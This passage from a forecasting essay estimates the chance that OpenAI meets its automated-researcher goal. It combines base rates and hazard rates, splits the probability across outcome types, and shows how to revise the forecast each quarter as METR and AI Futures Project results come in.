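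Agents also do little of the high-level planning that distinguishes a researcher from an assistant. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

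Suppose this evidence, taken together, is twice as likely if OpenAI is on course to meet the goal as if it isn't. That doubles the odds from 1 to 5, the base rate of 17%, to 2 to 5, or 29%. The adjustment applies only to the base rate, because Lifland and colleagues had already seen similar evidence and adjusting their forecast too would count it twice.

The average of 29% and 49% is 39%. None of the inputs is precise enough to justify the last digit, so 40% will do.

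| Input | Value | Data or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | 482 days | Data |
| Companies' technical goals met as stated | 0 of 4 | Data, though scoring them took judgment |
| Strength of the evidence of progress | Doubles the odds | Judgment |
| Chance based on Clark's forecast | 44% | Judgment |
| Chance based on Lifland and colleagues' forecast | 68% | Judgment |
| No long slowdown | 80% | Judgment |
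| Weight on base rate and on hazard rates | Half each | Judgment |

Most of the forecast is judgment, and readers who disagree can substitute their own estimates and recalculate. For example, reducing the chance of no long slowdown from 80% to 50% lowers the forecast from 39% to 34%.

### Spreading the probability over the outcomes

The other 60% has to cover every way of failing to meet the original goal. Of the four company goals that have come due, two were met as reworded, one was re-timed and one was dropped. Counting "missed" as a fourth kind of failure, the forecaster should add one case to each kind and four to the total. Of that 60%, 3/8 then goes to "met as reworded", 2/8 each to "re-timed" and "dropped", and 1/8 to "missed". Applying (k + 1) / (n + 2) to each kind separately would give shares that add up to more than 100%.

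Some facts about OpenAI justify adjusting these probabilities. The company already describes the 2028 system as working "under human supervision", so "met as reworded" should get about 50%. Altman and Pachocki listed the automated researcher first among the company's three main goals, so OpenAI is unlikely to drop it (perhaps 10%). The rest can be split between "re-timed", including a delay for safety reasons, at 30% and "missed" at 10%.

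The forecast as of 5 December 2026 is therefore:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Met as stated | 40% |
| Met as reworded | 30% |
| Re-timed | 18% |
| Dropped | 6% |
| Missed | 6% |

If OpenAI announces success whenever it can, there is a 70% chance that it will announce success by the deadline, and a 40% chance that it will have a system that matches what it described in October 2025. Someone betting on the announcement should therefore use 70%, while someone whose plans depend on the system should use 40%.

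The next table shows how the answer changes if a forecaster relies on a single reference class or forecast. It doesn't adjust for progress or slowdowns, and it keeps the same split among the failures. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Basis | Met as stated | Met as reworded | Re-timed | Dropped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | 1% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
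| Weapons programmes | 8% | 46% | 28% | 9% | 9% |
| AI companies' technical goals | 17% | 42% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| Famous deadlines, with the successes added | 33% | 33% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Clark | 44% | 28% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| State of AI Report predictions | 48% | 26% | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 68% | 16% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

This choice matters more than any other part of the procedure, because the chance of meeting the goal as stated ranges from 1% to 68% depending on it. The chance that OpenAI declares success, in either sense, varies much less, from about 50% to 84%.

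### Revising the forecast each quarter

If nothing else changes, the forecast should fall as time runs out. With a steady hazard rate, a 40% chance over 482 days becomes 1 − 0.6ʳ, where r is the share of those days left. The forecast falls more slowly at first if the rate is rising, as it should be if OpenAI's tools keep improving. The last column assumes the rate doubles every six months.

| Date, with no solution yet | Steady rate | Rising rate |
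|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 March 2027 | 34% | 38% |
| 5 June 2027 | 27% | 34% |
| 5 September 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 5 December 2027 | 12% | 20% |

When the probability of "met as stated" falls, the probabilities of the other outcomes rise by the same total. Assuming the steady rate and the same split, by December 2027 "met as reworded" would have a probability of 44% and "re-timed" 26%.

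Expecting this decline doesn't justify a lower estimate now, because OpenAI may succeed in the meantime. At the steady rate, there is a 9% chance of success by 5 March, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 91% chance of no success, which would lower it to 34%. The probability-weighted average is still 40%.

New evidence can easily change the forecast more than the passing of a quarter does. To avoid reading every announcement as good news, the forecaster should write down in advance what result would leave the forecast unchanged. If the trend in OpenAI's figures continues, agents should finish about 48% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in January 2027, 62% in April and 74% in July. The forecaster would have reason to raise the forecast if results were well above these, and to lower it if they were well below or if OpenAI stopped publishing them. A quarter in which OpenAI had not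 planned to publish anything should change the forecast very little.

The base rate will also change soon, because three more technical goals on Anthropic's roadmap come due on 1 January. If the company has met only the one it finished early, the record becomes one success in seven and the base rate rises from 17% to 22%. If it has met all three, the base rate rises to 44%, so the current figure, which is based on only four cases, is very uncertain.

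Forecasts about AI have recently needed large revisions. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model then could do this for tasks of about five hours. Within two months a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it justified a smaller revision than the 12-hour estimate alone would suggest.

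AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast, has had to revise its views in both directions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), founder Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after one quarter. By November, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic implied that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

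A forecaster who extrapolated from any one of those quarters would have been wrong by the next. A safer method is to keep the original question and test fixed, change only the inputs for which there is new evidence, and record the date and reason for each change.
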